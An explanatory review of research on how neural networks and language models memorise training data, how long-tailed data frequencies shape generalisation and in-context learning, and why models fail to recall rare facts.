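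Suppose a model predicts 30% of a passage's tokens correctly without training on it, 70% after training on one copy, 90% with two copies and 99% with ten. The first copy adds 40 percentage points and the second adds 20. Accuracy is highest with ten copies, but removing one of them would hardly lower it.

Reciting a passage also requires getting every token right. If each of 50 tokens has an independent 90% chance of being right, the model recites the whole passage correctly only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, this rises to 60%. A model can therefore learn a lot about a passage from a single copy without being able to recite it.

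### Copies, model size and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They prompted each model with the start of a passage from its training text and counted the passage as extractable if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Most passages have few copies, so they sampled equal numbers at each level of repetition. This exaggerates the total amount of memorisation but makes the trends visible.

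The extractable share rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, and it was low for passages with only a few. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 for the largest model. To check that the models weren't just good at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

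Repetition has a disproportionate effect on what models write without a prompt. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. A model that sampled directly from its training text would generate the repeated sequence only ten times as often. This may be partly because small gains in the probability of each token multiply. In a string of 25 tokens, raising the probability of each token from 0.6 to 0.8 makes the string more than 1,300 times as likely.

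As expected, removing duplicates greatly reduces copying. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and on two deduplicated versions of it. One 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in the original. After one pass through the original, 1.9% of the tokens the model generated without a prompt belonged to copied stretches of at least 50 tokens. Deduplication cut this to between 0.1% and 0.2%, and the models predicted new text at least as well. However, when Carlini and colleagues tested the same models, they found that deduplication hadn't reduced copying of passages that originally had more than about 100 copies, probably because some near-copies had survived.

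These rates depend on the test. Carlini and colleagues took the most probable token at each step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports that this method extracted 1.3% of the tested passages from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while repeated random sampling extracted up to 9%. The gap was wider for larger models and for text with more copies, so Carlini and colleagues' figures probably understate how much extraction increases with model size and with the number of copies.

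They also depend on how the model is trained. The Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained with "Goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the loss. *Apertus* (2025) reports that neither model could recite book passages inserted into its training text, even after 128 exposures. Training on a passage many times therefore doesn't necessarily make a model able to recite it.

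### Text known from a single document

Most tests of verbatim memorisation detect both widely repeated text, such as famous quotations and software licences, and private details from a single web page. To separate the two, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues adapted Feldman's score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares how accurately models predict a document's tokens when trained with and without that document.

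They trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Copies of a text lower one another's scores, as photographs of the same unusual bird do. Among news articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39).

The highest scores, around 0.6, were for unusual text such as recipes, passages in capital letters and pages that mixed languages. A report of a student's suspension from school scored 0.28. Automatically written notices about share options, which differed only in names and numbers, scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because models couldn't predict them well even after training on them.

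Some memorised articles helped the models predict new ones, usually because both reported the same event in similar words. But documents with scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on new text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these documents were of poor quality. This fits Feldman's argument that learners memorise useless rare examples along with useful ones.

The models in this experiment went through their data 60 times, far more than large language models usually do, so they saw even a unique document 60 times. The scores show which documents a model has to learn individually, but don't measure how much a large model retains from one reading.

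### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides language models' reproduction of training text into three kinds. Recitation is reproducing a passage that appears at least six times in the training data. Reconstruction is completing a predictable pattern, such as a list of rising numbers, which a model could continue without having seen it. Recollection covers everything else, including passages that appear only once.

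They applied this division to the Pythia models and counted a passage as memorised if a model could continue its first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32. Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorised passages in the model with 70 million parameters to 11.3% in the one with 12 billion. Larger models therefore recite more common text and also retain more rare text.

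Below six copies, each further copy made memorisation more likely. Above that, the number of copies had little effect in the statistical analysis, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rose steadily up to hundreds of copies. The analysis also controlled for how predictable each passage was to the model. Since repetition makes a passage more predictable, this control may have hidden some of the effect of repetition.

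Recollection is the least certain category. Much of the recollected text was legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that these passages are slight variants of common ones. An experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) supports the idea that a model doesn't always need exact copies to reproduce a passage. After every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences was removed from the training data, the retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of them word for word, so near-copies and general patterns must have supplied the missing text.

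Models can also retain traces of a text they can't recite. *Hubble* (2025) inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence into the training data a controlled number of times. With as few as four copies, models began to give the inserted paraphrase the higher probability more often than chance.

Researchers can use an artificial language to measure exactly how much a model knows beyond the general pattern. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used a grammar that allows two million equally likely sentences. A model that knows only the grammar should give each sentence a probability of one in two million, so any higher probability for the training sentences reflects memory of them. Early in training, small transformers approached this probability at the same pace on training and unseen sentences. Later, the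 larger ones exceeded it on the training sentences and became worse on the unseen ones. Generalisation may not precede memorisation as clearly in real text, since *Don't Forget!* (2026) found that much of the verbatim memorisation in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters happened early in training.

### Do memorised examples have their own neurons?

If a network stored memorised examples and general rules in separate parts, one could remove the examples and keep the rules. Earlier studies had placed memorisation mainly in the deeper layers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this on image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

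Researchers reset one layer at a time to its starting values and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, leaving the other layers unchanged. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had not used those images. The other layers therefore already contained the information needed to produce the wrong labels.

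Maini and colleagues then switched off the most important neurons for an image, one by one, until the network's answer changed. This took about 5 neurons for mislabelled images and 16 for correctly labelled ones, and in both cases the neurons were scattered over many layers. Memorised answers depend on fewer neurons, but this doesn't prove that those neurons store the label, because an answer that only narrowly beats the alternatives can also be changed by switching off only a few neurons.

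Training can force a clearer separation. In "example-tied dropout", some neurons are always active, while others are active only when the network trains on particular examples. Switching off the second group after training gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Accuracy with all neurons | Accuracy with only the shared neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabelled training images (share given the wrong label) | 99.3% | 3.1% |
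| Correctly labelled training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The gain on test images shows that forgetting wrong labels helps. But most of the supposedly correctly labelled images that the network forgot were unusual, ambiguous or in fact mislabelled, so the method also makes the network forget some of the rare examples that are worth memorising according to the long tail theory.

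### Removing directions that few inputs use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation in directions instead of neurons. A direction is a pattern of changes across many weights, which are the parameters that connect neurons. The curvature of a direction measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in that pattern.

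For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them stops the model from reciting the passage correctly. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over many passages. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others, while a second has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The first direction's average curvature is 0.1 and the second's is 1. Memorised passages are therefore most likely to be found in directions with low average curvature, while directions with high average curvature are used for many inputs.

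Merullo and colleagues deleted the low-curvature directions from the feed-forward parts of three layers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Share of original accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
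| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The curvature edit needs no list of passages to forget, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. A rival method that trains on such a list removed the listed kind of text about as well, but the model could still recite 60% of a separate set of historical quotations, compared with 16% after the curvature edit. However, the curvature edit made the model about 20% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. The researchers also warn that the memorised passages might resurface after further training.

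The edited model was worse at arithmetic. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums, or a precise mechanism for calculation that few other tasks use. The experiment doesn't show which, so a low-curvature direction doesn't necessarily store memorised data.

Accuracy fell more on rarer kinds of fact than on common ones. It barely changed for countries' largest cities but fell by 78% of its original value for companies' chief executives. The ordering by frequency is approximate, because it relies on measurements from an older model with different training data. Still, the result suggests that common facts depend more than rare ones on widely shared directions.

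Recitation suffered most, even though models mainly recite text with many copies. One possible explanation is that the number of different contexts matters more than the number of copies. A software licence may occur thousands of times in the same words, and the directions that store it are useful for little else. A large city comes up in many different sentences, so training probably connects it to much of what the model has learned. Merullo and colleagues didn't test this directly.

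### Irregular verbs

English past tenses also show that learners can need to store frequent items individually but not rare ones. The most common verbs, such as "be", "have", "go" and "say", are irregular, so learners have to memorise their past tenses. Most rare verbs follow the rule of adding "-ed". Irregular forms that people seldom hear tend to be replaced by regular ones, as "holp" was by "helped".

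For a learner that knows the "-ed" rule, there are four cases:

| Past tense | Frequency | What the learner needs | Effect of removing one occurrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| went | common | the stored form | almost none |
| smote | rare | the stored form | large |
| walked | common | the rule | almost none |
| abseiled | rare | the rule | almost none |

Only "smote" would count as memorised under Feldman's score. The learner has also stored "went" individually, but "went" would score low because many other occurrences remain when one is removed from the training data.

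## When does a long tail push a network toward general rules?

Rare regular verbs such as "abseil" might help a learner to find the "-ed" rule. Storing one verb's past tense lowers the loss only when that verb appears again. If thousands of verbs are each rare, a rule that works for all of them lowers the loss far more than any one stored answer. Experiments on prompts, arithmetic and sums of digits support versions of this idea, but only under certain conditions.

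### Answering from the prompt

In-context learning is answering from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. In-weights learning, the ordinary kind, stores answers in the parameters. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which kinds of training data lead to each.

In one experiment, a transformer was trained on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight labelled drawings, followed by one more for the transformer to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. But in most sequences the final character also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could copy its label from there instead. Words in text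 cluster in a similar way, a property called burstiness. For example, an unusual surname may occur ten times in one news article and then not again for millions of words.

In-context learning and in-weights learning both gave the right answer in training, so the researchers tested them separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model two characters that were not in the training data, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and then asked it to label another drawing of one of them. To test in-weights learning, they asked it to label a character from the training data that was not among the eight examples.

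The model relied more on the prompt when there were many rare classes. As the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, each one appeared less often, and in-context learning improved while in-weights learning got worse. Rotating and flipping the drawings to make 12,800 classes strengthened both effects. Fewer exposures per class don't fully explain the change, because the model with 1,600 classes had stored much less even after the same number of exposures. In-context learning also required burstiness, since copying from the prompt is useless if the prompt never contains the answer.

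All classes were equally common in these experiments, and no model was good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues then gave the 12,800 classes Zipf frequencies with various exponents. With an exponent of 1, a single model both learned the ten most common classes in its weights and learned new characters from the prompt. Those ten classes make up about 29% of draws at that exponent, so they recur often enough to store, while the prompt remains useful for the other 12,790. Steeper distributions weakened in-context learning. With an exponent of 3, three classes make up 97% of the data, so a model can do well by storing those.

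The large number of rare classes therefore produced in-context learning, while the skew let in-weights learning exist alongside it. Word frequencies in many languages also have an exponent near 1, but the researchers caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

The model learned a general method for dealing with rare characters, which worked almost as well on characters it had never seen. It never learned the rare classes themselves. When it had to answer from its weights, its accuracy on classes outside the top ten was no better than chance at any exponent. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, never learned the general method from the same kind of data, even with as many parameters as the transformer.

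### Why the ability can fade

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained similar models for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, although every training sequence contained the answer. The training loss was still falling, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the disappearance.

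A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak of in-context learning and made its decline more gradual, as did a larger number of equally common classes. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. Deeper models lost the ability as quickly as shallower ones, but wider models lost it more slowly. A penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent this decline, though the model then stored few or no labels. The penalty worked when Singh and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward layers, where transformers store most associations, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. This suggests that storing labels reduced the model's use of the prompt.

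*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, by Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), explains the fading of in-context learning with a simple model that either recalls a stored answer or copies from the prompt, depending on which has the lower expected error for each input. The avoidable error of a stored answer falls roughly as (ln N)/N, where N is the number of examples of that input, so going from 10 examples to 1,000 cuts it about thirtyfold. Copying has a minimum error that more training can't remove, because the prompt also contains irrelevant labels. Copying therefore works better for rare classes until the model has seen enough examples of them for recall to be more accurate. In a heavy-tailed dataset, some classes take a very long time to reach that point, which fits the delay that Singh's group observed. The paper also reports that fine-tuning Gemini Nano, a small Google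 language model, to memorise certain data could reduce its in-context learning.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined why copying fades in a two-layer transformer even when it solves the whole training task. The model ended up with a hybrid method. It had stored which label belonged to each character, but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the labels of the two examples in the prompt, the model followed the prompt early in training and the stored labels later.

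Copying and the hybrid method used nearly the same second layer, so learning one helped with the other. A network trained on data that could be solved only by copying made little progress, but it learned to copy quickly when given the second layer of a network trained on the usual data. The two methods competed for the first layer, and the hybrid eventually replaced copying, probably because copying requires matching two different drawings of a character, whereas a stored label never varies. In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the exact drawing the model had to label.

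These were small models trained on artificial sequences. Large language models retain both abilities, and nobody has shown that they go through the same cycle.

### Multi-step problems with skewed practice

Skewed data can also help a network learn rules that it stores in its weights. In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 600 million parameters to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3, giving only the final answer. In one training set, the numbers from 1 to 50 were equally common. In the other, their frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, with the common numbers chosen at random, and the rarest number appeared less than a quarter as often as in the balanced set. The model trained on skewed data got about 82% of the test expressions right, compared with about 64% for the model trained on balanced data, even though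 the test used all the numbers equally often, which should have favoured balanced training.

The difference was larger in a task called state tracking, which is like following five cups in a row while someone rearranges them four times, each time in one of the 120 possible ways. The model is given the four rearrangements and has to output the final order. A small transformer learned this almost perfectly when the frequencies of the rearrangements followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, but failed to learn it when all the rearrangements were equally frequent.

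### Why equal frequencies flatten the loss

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues analysed a simpler problem. It has d skills, each with a hidden sign, +1 or −1, which training has to recover. An example lists k skills, and its label is the product of their signs, so four skills with the signs +1, −1, −1 and −1 give −1. The network has one adjustable number for each skill and predicts the label by multiplying the numbers of the listed skills. Each number starts at a small random value.

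Suppose k is 4 and there are 10,000 equally common skills. An example that contains a given skill shows only how that skill's sign relates to the product of three other unknown signs. Over many examples, this product is positive about as often as negative, so the average label across examples containing any given skill is close to zero, whatever that skill's sign. Small changes to the network's parameters therefore barely affect the loss, and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

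With a power-law exponent of 1.5, the most common skill makes up 39% of draws. If one of the four positions holds a rare skill, there is a 6% chance that the other three all hold the most common one. Three copies of a sign multiply to the sign itself, so the label then shows whether the two skills have the same sign. Knowing which skills share a sign is enough to predict every label, because reversing every sign leaves a product of four unchanged. If all skills were equally common, the chance that the other three positions all held a particular skill would be one in a trillion.

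The mathematics gives the size of the effect. The part of the gradient step that moves skill j towards its correct sign is proportional to

p_j × A^(k−1), where A = Σ pᵢ wᵢ wᵢ*

Here pᵢ is the frequency of skill i, wᵢ is the network's number for it and wᵢ* is its true sign. A measures how well the network's numbers agree with the true signs, giving more weight to common skills. If the starting numbers are typically of size r, A is about 0.01r with equal frequencies and 0.42r with the power law, so A³ is about 75,000 times larger with the power law. The rarest skill is about 260 times less common than it would be with equal frequencies, but its initial training signal is nearly 300 times stronger.

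Learning frequent skills then helps the network learn rare ones. If r is 0.1, learning the ten most common skills raises A from about 0.04 to 0.77. This makes A³ about 6,000 times larger, and the training signal for every other skill grows by the same factor.

When all d skills are equally frequent and each example uses k of them, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient-based training needs on the order of d^(k/2) examples, or a similarly large number of steps. When the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, they prove that on the order of d^(2α) examples are enough if k is even and the network's structure already includes the multiplication. The power-law bound is lower when k is greater than 4α. With 1,000 skills, eight per example and an exponent of 1.5, the bounds are 10¹² examples for equal frequencies and 10⁹ for the power law, ignoring constants.

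With only four skills per example and the same exponent, however, the bounds are d² for balanced data and d³ for the power law, so the theorems don't prove that skew helps with the four-step state-tracking task. The d^(2α) bound may be higher than what training needs, but the evidence that skew helps with short problems comes from the experiments.

### How far does the benefit of skew extend?

The state-tracking network learned in the order the theory predicts. It first learned to combine common rearrangements. After that, examples with one rare rearrangement and three common ones produced larger gradients than examples with one rare rearrangement and three moderately common ones. Accuracy on the rarest rearrangements improved last and slowly, because they seldom came up.

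The amount of skew involves a trade-off between early learning and final performance on the tail. Exponents of 0.5 and 0.75 were too small for the network to learn the task. An exponent of 1.5 gave the fastest start, but 1 and 1.25 did better on the tail by the end. Skew still helped when Wang and colleagues ranked the rearrangements randomly or reversed their usual order, so the benefit doesn't come only from making the easy ones common.

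Most of these tasks required the network to answer without writing out its reasoning. This makes learning unusually hard because the network gets no feedback on its intermediate steps. Skew also helped with maths word problems whose training examples included worked solutions, so the benefit isn't limited to tasks without written reasoning. The network eventually learned state tracking from balanced data too, when training started with single rearrangements and gradually moved up to sequences of four. It went through long periods of little progress, which adding skew shortened. All the tasks were synthetic, so it is unclear whether changing the frequencies in real text would have a similar effect.

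### Combining features seen only once

In Feldman's theory, memorising a rare example helps with later examples that resemble it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorising can also help with examples that resemble nothing in the training data, if the model can combine what it has memorised.

The theory concerns a linear model, which works like adding up a shopping bill. Suppose the learner has seen thousands of bills and knows the price of bread (2) and milk (1). One bill lists bread, milk and saffron and comes to 9, so saffron costs 6. Another lists bread and vanilla and comes to 7, so vanilla costs 5. The learner can now work out that saffron and vanilla together cost 11, although it has seen each only once, on separate bills.

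This works only if the rare items can be separated. If saffron and vanilla had appeared only once, together, the data would determine the sum of their prices but not each price. Zhou and colleagues prove that when frequencies fall steeply enough with rank, most examples contain at most one rare feature. A model that fits the training data exactly then recovers nearly all the features in that data, including most of those that appear only once. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², combining t such features gives an expected squared error of about tσ², apart from logarithmic factors. In simulations, errors rose when the power-law exponent fell to 1, because rare features then appeared together more often.

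They tested neural networks on a similar task, predicting the sum of three handwritten digits. Low digits were common in training and 9 was the rarest. Every test example contained a new drawing of a 9, usually in a combination of digits absent from training. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results did well. A network that took in the three images together, as if they were the colour channels of one picture, did much worse. The networks that processed the images separately had a suitable structure built in, whereas the other had to learn that each digit contributes independently to the sum.

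Zhou and colleagues then added ten Omniglot characters to the training data. Each had its own value from 0 to 9 and appeared in a single training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. The table shows the loss on the test examples with and without strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters and made the networks fit the training data less closely.

| How the network combines the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
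| --- | --- | --- |
| Separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

With weight decay, training loss was still below 0.06 in every case, but the separate networks did far worse on the new combinations. The network that mixed the images from the start did badly with or without weight decay, although it had also memorised the training data. Memorising therefore helped only the networks that could combine what they had memorised. Weight decay affects more than memorisation, so it may have harmed the networks in other ways. The test reused the same ten drawings, so it doesn't show that a network can recognise a character in someone else's handwriting after seeing it once.

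A penalty on large parameters preserved a general ability in Singh's experiments but damaged one here. This is probably because copying from a prompt works without stored labels, while adding up three values requires knowing each of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that storing a wrong value would do harm here. If the saffron bill contained a misprint, every later total that included saffron would be wrong.

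### Skills that share a rule and facts that don't

Random bit strings can be used to test the effect of a long tail when there is no general rule to learn. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* describes training on 100,000 strings of 100 random bits each, with Zipf frequencies. Rare strings needed fewer presentations than common ones because they appeared later in training, when the model had become better at memorising. In 12-layer models, a string 100 times rarer than another needed about 1/25 as many presentations, up to a limit that depended on the model's size.

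When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones, accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. The attention layers had learned a reusable way to identify a string from its opening bits, while the feed-forward layers stored the strings themselves. Frequent strings therefore helped the model store rare ones, but didn't help it predict strings it hadn't seen.

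Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and found that skew in how often each person appeared helped a model learn to attend to names. The model still had to learn each person's birthplace separately, because nothing in one biography reveals another person's birthplace. The amount of skew that produced the most knowledge was greater when there were more people or less training time, since learning to attend to names then took up more of the run. If a few people dominated the data too heavily, the model overfitted to them.

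Even when a shared rule exists, skew can hurt generalisation by reducing the variety of combinations in the training data. In the arithmetic and state-tracking experiments, each step was drawn independently, so even a rare step appeared with many different other steps. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training images, image generators handled new combinations better when trained on many combinations than when trained on more examples of a few.

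*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested tasks built from chains of simple operations. On its more diverse benchmark, making some pairs of operations much more common than others lowered accuracy on new combinations, both for models that answered directly and for models that worked step by step. Making some operations more common at particular positions in the chain also lowered it. Skew helped in one set of experiments and hurt in the other, possibly because it mainly helps when training on balanced data would get stuck. If a network can learn the task from balanced data, skew gives it fewer examples of the rare parts and little benefit.

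Many real questions require both a general rule and arbitrary facts. Wang and colleagues also tested questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Bob?", using a world of up to 50 people with 20 randomly assigned relations each, or up to 1,000 facts. The model learned to answer three-step questions much sooner when some relations were more common than others. All such questions require following a chain of relations, and practice with common relations can improve that skill. But practice with other chains can't teach the model who Bob's teacher is.

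## Why do language models get rare facts wrong?

A language model has to learn arbitrary facts, such as who taught Bob, from text that states them. In 2022, the evidence suggested that models got rare facts wrong because they had never learned them. Tests show that newer models store many of these facts but often can't recall them. Neither finding explains why a model without an answer makes one up instead of declining to answer.

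### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant training documents. They found these documents with entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Searching for one wording would have missed documents, because text can state a fact in many ways.

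The counts are approximate, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, these simpler counts did not correlate with accuracy.

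The models answered trivia questions from memory. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% right when there were around ten relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy also increased with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters.

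Questions about rare facts do not appear to be harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and models given the relevant paragraph showed the same trend.

### Deleting the documents and retraining

To test whether the documents were the cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the collection of web pages used in the deduplication experiments. They picked 100 questions at each level of document count, deleted all the relevant documents, and trained a new model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the original model already did badly on them.

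The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Deleting every document that mentions two famous names also removes much other information about them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relevant text matters, but it can't show how much each statement of a fact adds to accuracy. It also provides little direct evidence about rare facts, because accuracy on those was already close to zero before the deletions.

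Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending this trend, they calculated that matching people, or a strong system built for question answering, would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. They didn't expect more data to help much either. A fivefold increase usually brought small gains, and the five text collections they compared covered much the same facts, with rank correlations between their document counts ranging from 0.87 to 0.97.

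A lack of storage space can't explain a number this large. At 2 bits per parameter, 10¹⁸ parameters could hold more than 100 million times as much as Allen-Zhu and Li believe English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. The line shows how slowly accuracy improved with size when the training method stayed the same, so it doesn't set a limit on what a better-trained model of ordinary size could learn.

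### Facts that models store but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests encoding and recall separately. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

To test whether a model had encoded the fact, they gave it the article's text up to Paterson's name, typically about 100 words. In one version of the test, the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question about what came next. The model made eight attempts at each version, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were correct.

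Four questions tested whether a model could recall the fact without the article. Two direct questions, worded differently, asked for the bassist, and two reverse questions gave Paterson's name and asked for the band. A model had to answer all four correctly to pass. The remaining four questions were multiple-choice versions of these.

Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models the recall test twice, once with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) and once without. They did not allow reasoning in the encoding test. The table shows the results for some of the models, as percentages of all the facts.

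| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but never recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
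| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. In the Gemma family, larger models encoded far more facts, but the share they encoded and never recalled also grew, from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. Small models mostly fail because they haven't stored the fact, as one would expect from their limited capacity. Kandpal's group may have seen the same thing in the models of 2022, but they measured only accuracy, which can't distinguish a failure to store a fact from a failure to recall it.

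The difference between popular and rare facts lies mostly in recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
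| Encoded facts recalled directly or with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

The model had failed to encode 5.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages, and had encoded another 35% but couldn't directly recall them. The recall gap was often more than 25 points in other frontier models, but in the three smallest Gemma models it was not much larger than the encoding gap.

Models also had more trouble with reverse questions. GPT-5 could answer direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and reverse questions for 74%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could therefore recognise the link in both directions but had difficulty producing the answer in reverse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall depends on how closely a question matches the text from which the model learned the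 fact.

The order in which documents state a fact could explain why rare facts are harder to recall. Many documents mention a popular fact, such as who plays bass in a band. Some name the band first and others the bassist, so a question in either direction resembles something in the training data. A rare fact may appear in only one order. This is a plausible guess, because page views don't show how the training text stated each fact. Differences in wording probably matter less, since none of 104 comparisons between questions phrased like the article and questions phrased conversationally showed a significant difference.

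### What does reasoning recover?

Models trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The size of the gain is surprising because each question is about a single fact and requires no chain of deductions.

Calderon and colleagues think reasoning is more likely to help a model find a stored fact than to help it infer the answer from other things it knows. For example, a model asked where the band Oasis first played might write about the band's early years in Manchester, and this text resembles the context in which it learned the answer. Reasoning could also make answers more varied, so that one of eight attempts is more likely to be right by luck, but extra variety can't explain why reasoning made these models right more consistently.

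The researchers acknowledge that inference could explain part of the pattern, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning may also require special training. When the researchers prompted the Gemma models, which had no such training, to reason step by step, the models were more likely to be right at least once across repeated attempts but less likely to be right every time.

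Frontier models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by reasoning. Reasoning takes extra computation, so a model must either reason about every question or detect when direct recall will fail, which nobody yet has a dependable way to do.

### How much do these tests prove?

A model has to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four recall tests to count as able to recall it. GPT-5 passed all four for about 65% of the facts it had encoded. It passed the direct questions, which ask for a fact in the same direction as the article states it, for 83%. About half of its recall failures therefore involve facts that it could state in that direction.

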